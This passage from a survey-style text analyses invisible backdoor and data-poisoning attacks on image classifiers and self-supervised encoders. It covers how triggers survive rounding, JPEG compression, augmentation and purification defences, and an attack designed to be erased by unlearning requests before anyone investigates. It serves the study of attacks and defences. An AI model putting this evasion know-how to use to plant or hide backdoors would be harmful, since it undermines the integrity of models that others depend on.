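A trigger saved in an image file has to survive rounding to whole grey levels. LIRA's maximum change of 1.275 turns a pixel value of 120 into 121.275, which rounds to 121, so the trigger survives as a change of one level. A change of 0.4 gives 120.4, which rounds back to 120, so the change is lost.

Rounding erases changes smaller than half a level. If LIRA's noise were spread evenly between −1.275 and 1.275, rounding would erase about 39% of the changes and turn the rest into changes of one level. At $\varepsilon = 0.002$ the largest change is 0.51, and rounding would erase 98% of evenly spread noise. If the generator instead pushed nearly every value to the limit, rounding would roughly double the size of the trigger. Doan and colleagues' supplement doesn't mention rounding, so the result at 0.002 may hold only for someone who can feed unrounded numbers into the model.

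An attacker who expects rounding can get around it by changing 40% of the pixels by one grey level. The average change is still 0.4 levels, and the file can store it. The maximum change is then one level, or $\varepsilon = 0.0039$, which is within the range where LIRA works almost perfectly. Rounding therefore sets a minimum size for each pixel change but makes the trigger only slightly more visible.

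### Compression and blurring

JPEG compression is a bigger obstacle. It splits an image into 8×8-pixel blocks, writes each block as a sum of 64 waves, and rounds each wave's strength to a multiple of a set step size. At medium quality, the standard steps for brightness range from 10 to 121 and are generally larger for finer detail. Random noise of one grey level changes each strength by only about 1, so rounding erases most of it.

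A smooth trigger survives much better. Brightening the whole block by 3 levels puts the entire change into one wave, whose strength rises by $8 \times 3 = 24$. This is larger than the wave's step of 16, so the change can't disappear.

Blurring has a similar effect. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours cuts noise that is independent from pixel to pixel to a third of its size, because the random values partly cancel, but it barely affects a pattern that changes slowly across the picture.

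*LADDER* (2024) places the trigger in low frequencies. It searches for triggers with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, and scores them on several goals rather than attack success alone. The search needs no knowledge of the victim's model. Across five datasets, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, and its reported robustness to image processing was 90%, about 50% higher on average than that of earlier stealthy attacks.

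For this attack, the smoothness that makes the trigger durable also helps hide it in the frequency spectrum, because a smooth trigger lacks the excess fine detail that Zeng and colleagues' method detects. Durability is more likely to conflict with hiding the trigger from people. People easily noticed Barni and colleagues' smooth stripes, so a smooth pattern has to be weaker or better matched to the picture than fine noise.

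### Augmentation and purification

Most victims also randomly alter their training images, for instance by cropping and rotating them. An attacker who runs the training can crop an image first and then compute a trigger for the result, but a data poisoner has to put the trigger into the file, and the victim's software then crops or rotates it along with the image. Doan and colleagues cropped and rotated images when training LIRA but not when testing it, so their success rates don't cover triggered images that are rotated afterwards.

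Victims with little data may use an image generator to produce new variants of each picture. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that existing triggers work poorly in this setting. COMBAT, a clean-label attack that adds learned noise, averaged a 22.7% success rate across six small datasets when it poisoned real photographs, and 7.9% when it poisoned generated ones.

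Their explanation is that a clean classifier stays more confident about generated images than about real ones after the trigger is added, so training does less to teach the victim's network the trigger. On ten ImageNet classes, the average confidence was 0.45 for generated images and 0.33 for real ones. On pet photographs, however, the values were 0.30 and 0.29, and COMBAT's success still fell from 18.1% to 4.4%, so something else must be contributing.

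Xiang and colleagues' own attack changes the image while the generator is still producing it. The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from a noisy representation and removes the noise step by step. Partway through, the attack replaces the representation $z$ with

$$z' = (1+w)\,z + b$$

limits the size of the change, and lets the generator finish. The attacker learns $w$ and $b$ once and uses them for every image. This raised average success to 71.7%. Here "latent" refers to the generator's internal representation, so the attack doesn't necessarily have latent stealth in the classifier.

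Xiang and colleagues then applied DataElixir, a defence that uses a diffusion model to remove trigger features and restore clean ones. The attack's success rate fell from 98.3% to 78.3% on a small version of CIFAR-10, from 72.4% to 51.2% on the ImageNet classes, and from 97.6% to 81.5% on celebrity faces. Even at 51.2%, the attack is a serious threat. But they didn't test an ordinary pixel trigger against DataElixir, so the results don't show that working inside the generator made the attack more durable. The density-aware attack did much worse against SampDetox, another image-cleaning method.

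Twenty viewers who had to pick the triggered image out of five were wrong 80.2% of the time, about the 80% expected from guessing. This invisibility differs from LIRA's because the generator redraws the picture, so the triggered image blends in with other generated images but may differ noticeably from its original.

### Why self-supervised models ignore faint triggers

Augmentation hinders an attacker even more when training is based on it. In self-supervised learning, an image encoder learns from unlabelled pictures to turn each into a latent representation. A common method makes two randomly altered copies of a picture, for instance by cropping it, shifting its colours or turning it grey, and trains the encoder to give both the same representation. Other people then train small classifiers on top of the encoder.

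In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (CVPR 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested triggers made for ordinary classifiers on self-supervised encoders. With an existing method for backdooring encoders, WaNet's warp succeeded 10.9% of the time on average over six pairs of datasets. Two photo filters reached 25.9% and 21.5%. A visible patch, used in a separate attack, reached 96.9%. On a larger encoder pretrained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues' noise succeeded only 11.0% of the time.

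The explanation is that the encoder has learned to ignore small changes, and a faint trigger looks like one of them. The appendix of *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) gives a short proof for an idealised case. Let $F$ be an encoder that has learned its task perfectly, so that

$$F(A_1(x)) = F(A_2(x))$$

for every picture $x$ and every pair of alterations $A_1$ and $A_2$ used in training. If the trigger $T$ is one of those alterations, then $F(T(x)) = F(A_1(x))$, and the trigger can't move the picture towards the target class.

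The proof is correct, but it shows only that an encoder can't have such a backdoor and still do its original task perfectly. Its stated conclusion, that an attacker can't inject the backdoor, is too strong because the attacker in this setting can retrain the encoder, which then no longer ignores every alteration. WaNet's warp also isn't among the alterations used in training. Zhang and colleagues argue that the encoder learns to ignore similar changes too, and they found that a model struggled to tell warped images from ordinary altered ones.

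Their answer is to learn a trigger that differs from the alterations. A U-Net produces the triggered image $x'$, and the objective includes the term

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{q\in\{H,S,V,L\}} \big\|q(x') - q(\tilde x)\big\|_2$$

where $\tilde x$ is a randomly altered copy and $H$, $S$, $V$ and $L$ are the hue, saturation, value and lightness of each pixel. The minus sign rewards a trigger whose colours differ from those of the altered copies. A second term pulls the representation of $x'$ towards pictures of the target class, and a third keeps $x'$ close to the original image.

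This attack succeeded 99.1% of the time on average and barely changed clean accuracy. In a viewing test modelled on WaNet's, the fooling rate was 49.5%, close to guessing, although some images had slight but noticeable colour shifts.

The colour term explains only part of the improvement. With CIFAR-10 as the downstream task, WaNet succeeded 10.3% of the time and the full attack 99.6%. Without the colour term, the full attack's success rate fell to 67.8%. When the team instead stopped training the generator to move pictures towards the target class, it fell to 10.2%. So most of the gain over WaNet seems to come from learning a trigger that the encoder can respond to, and a smaller part from avoiding the alterations.

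The colour term mattered more for durability. Under random noise that imitates a camera sensor, the full attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while the version without the colour term succeeded 12% to 61% of the time. The full attack's success rate also stayed high in most tests with JPEG compression, and was still at least 91% when a defender added noise directly to the colour values during both training and use.

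### A backdoor meant to be removed

Most attackers want a backdoor to last, but the attacker in *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) wants to erase it after use, before anyone investigates. The method relies on machine unlearning, which adjusts a model's weights to remove the influence of particular training examples. Companies may offer this because privacy law lets people ask for their data to be deleted. The attacker contributes correctly labelled images with a faint trigger, carries out the attack, and then asks the company to unlearn some of those images.

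Song and colleagues find a suitable trigger by simulating both steps on their own model. They train a generator to produce a trigger that works before unlearning and fails afterwards. They also require a clean model to classify triggered images correctly, so the training includes a version of the clean-model control. They filter fine detail out of the trigger and blur it slightly so that it doesn't depend on the detail that compression destroys.

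They varied the trigger's strength $\eta$, which multiplies the generator's noise, at a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger strength | Success before unlearning | Success after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 71.8% | 9.7% |
| 0.08 | 98.4% | 25.1% |
| 0.12 | 99.9% | 44.4% |
| 0.16 | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| 0.20 | 99.8% | 40.1% |

Up to a strength of 0.12, a stronger trigger works more often and is harder to remove. Going from 0.08 to 0.12 barely raises initial success but nearly doubles the success that remains after attempted removal. An attacker therefore has reason to go beyond 0.08 only if they want the backdoor to survive removal.

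Raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 5% had a similar effect. Attack success rose from 69.7% to 98.4% before unlearning and from 5.3% to 25.1% after it. This comparison is harder to interpret because the share of poisoned images deleted may also have changed. Song and colleagues list 250 deleted images for CIFAR-10. If that number stayed fixed, they deleted every poisoned image at the lowest rate but only a tenth of them at the highest.

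The removal is also easy to notice because it lowers clean accuracy. Deleting 250 images reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 90.1% with one unlearning method and to 82.9% with a more thorough one. An 11-point drop after a small deletion request would give a company good reason to look at the request more closely.

### What each kind of stealth demands

The next table compares what attackers need for several of these methods.

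| Attack | What it hides | Access needed | Extra computation | What the attacker must anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU | Trigger | Training images and labels | Under two hours on one graphics processor | A similar type of network |
| LIRA | Trigger | Control of training | A generator trained with the model | Little |
| Zhang and colleagues' encoder attack | Trigger | A trained encoder and the ability to retrain it | A generator trained with the encoder | The alterations used in training |
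| Adap-Patch | Latent traces | Training images and labels | Very little | Tests for separate latent groups |
| Wasserstein backdoor | Trigger and latent traces | Control of training | A generator and a distance calculation | Tests for separate latent groups |
| Grond | Trigger and traces in the weights | Control of training | A trigger search and a check after every epoch | Pruning based on unusual channels |

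Computation rarely limits these attacks. LIRA's 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 cover 50 million clean images of 32×32 pixels, counting repeats, plus their triggered copies. Lin and colleagues' victim models train on over 100 million ImageNet images, counted the same way, with 49 times as many pixels each.

How much an attacker loses by hiding a backdoor depends heavily on their access. An attacker who controls training can use a faint trigger with almost no loss, and Grond's attack success falls by only about two percentage points when it spreads its backdoor over many channels. Directly editing the weights of a finished model can do more damage. One of Eggen and colleagues' ResNets lost nine percentage points of clean accuracy this way. An attacker who can only poison the training data faces harder choices. Adap-Patch, for example, hides well in latent space, but the attacker has to activate it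 with visible patches.

Attackers can easily learn how a defence works because researchers publish their methods, but designing an attack to evade one defence doesn't protect it against others, as Neural Cleanse's successes against Adap-Patch show. A trigger is also harder to revise than a defence, because the attacker usually can't change what the network recognises once the victim has the model or the data.
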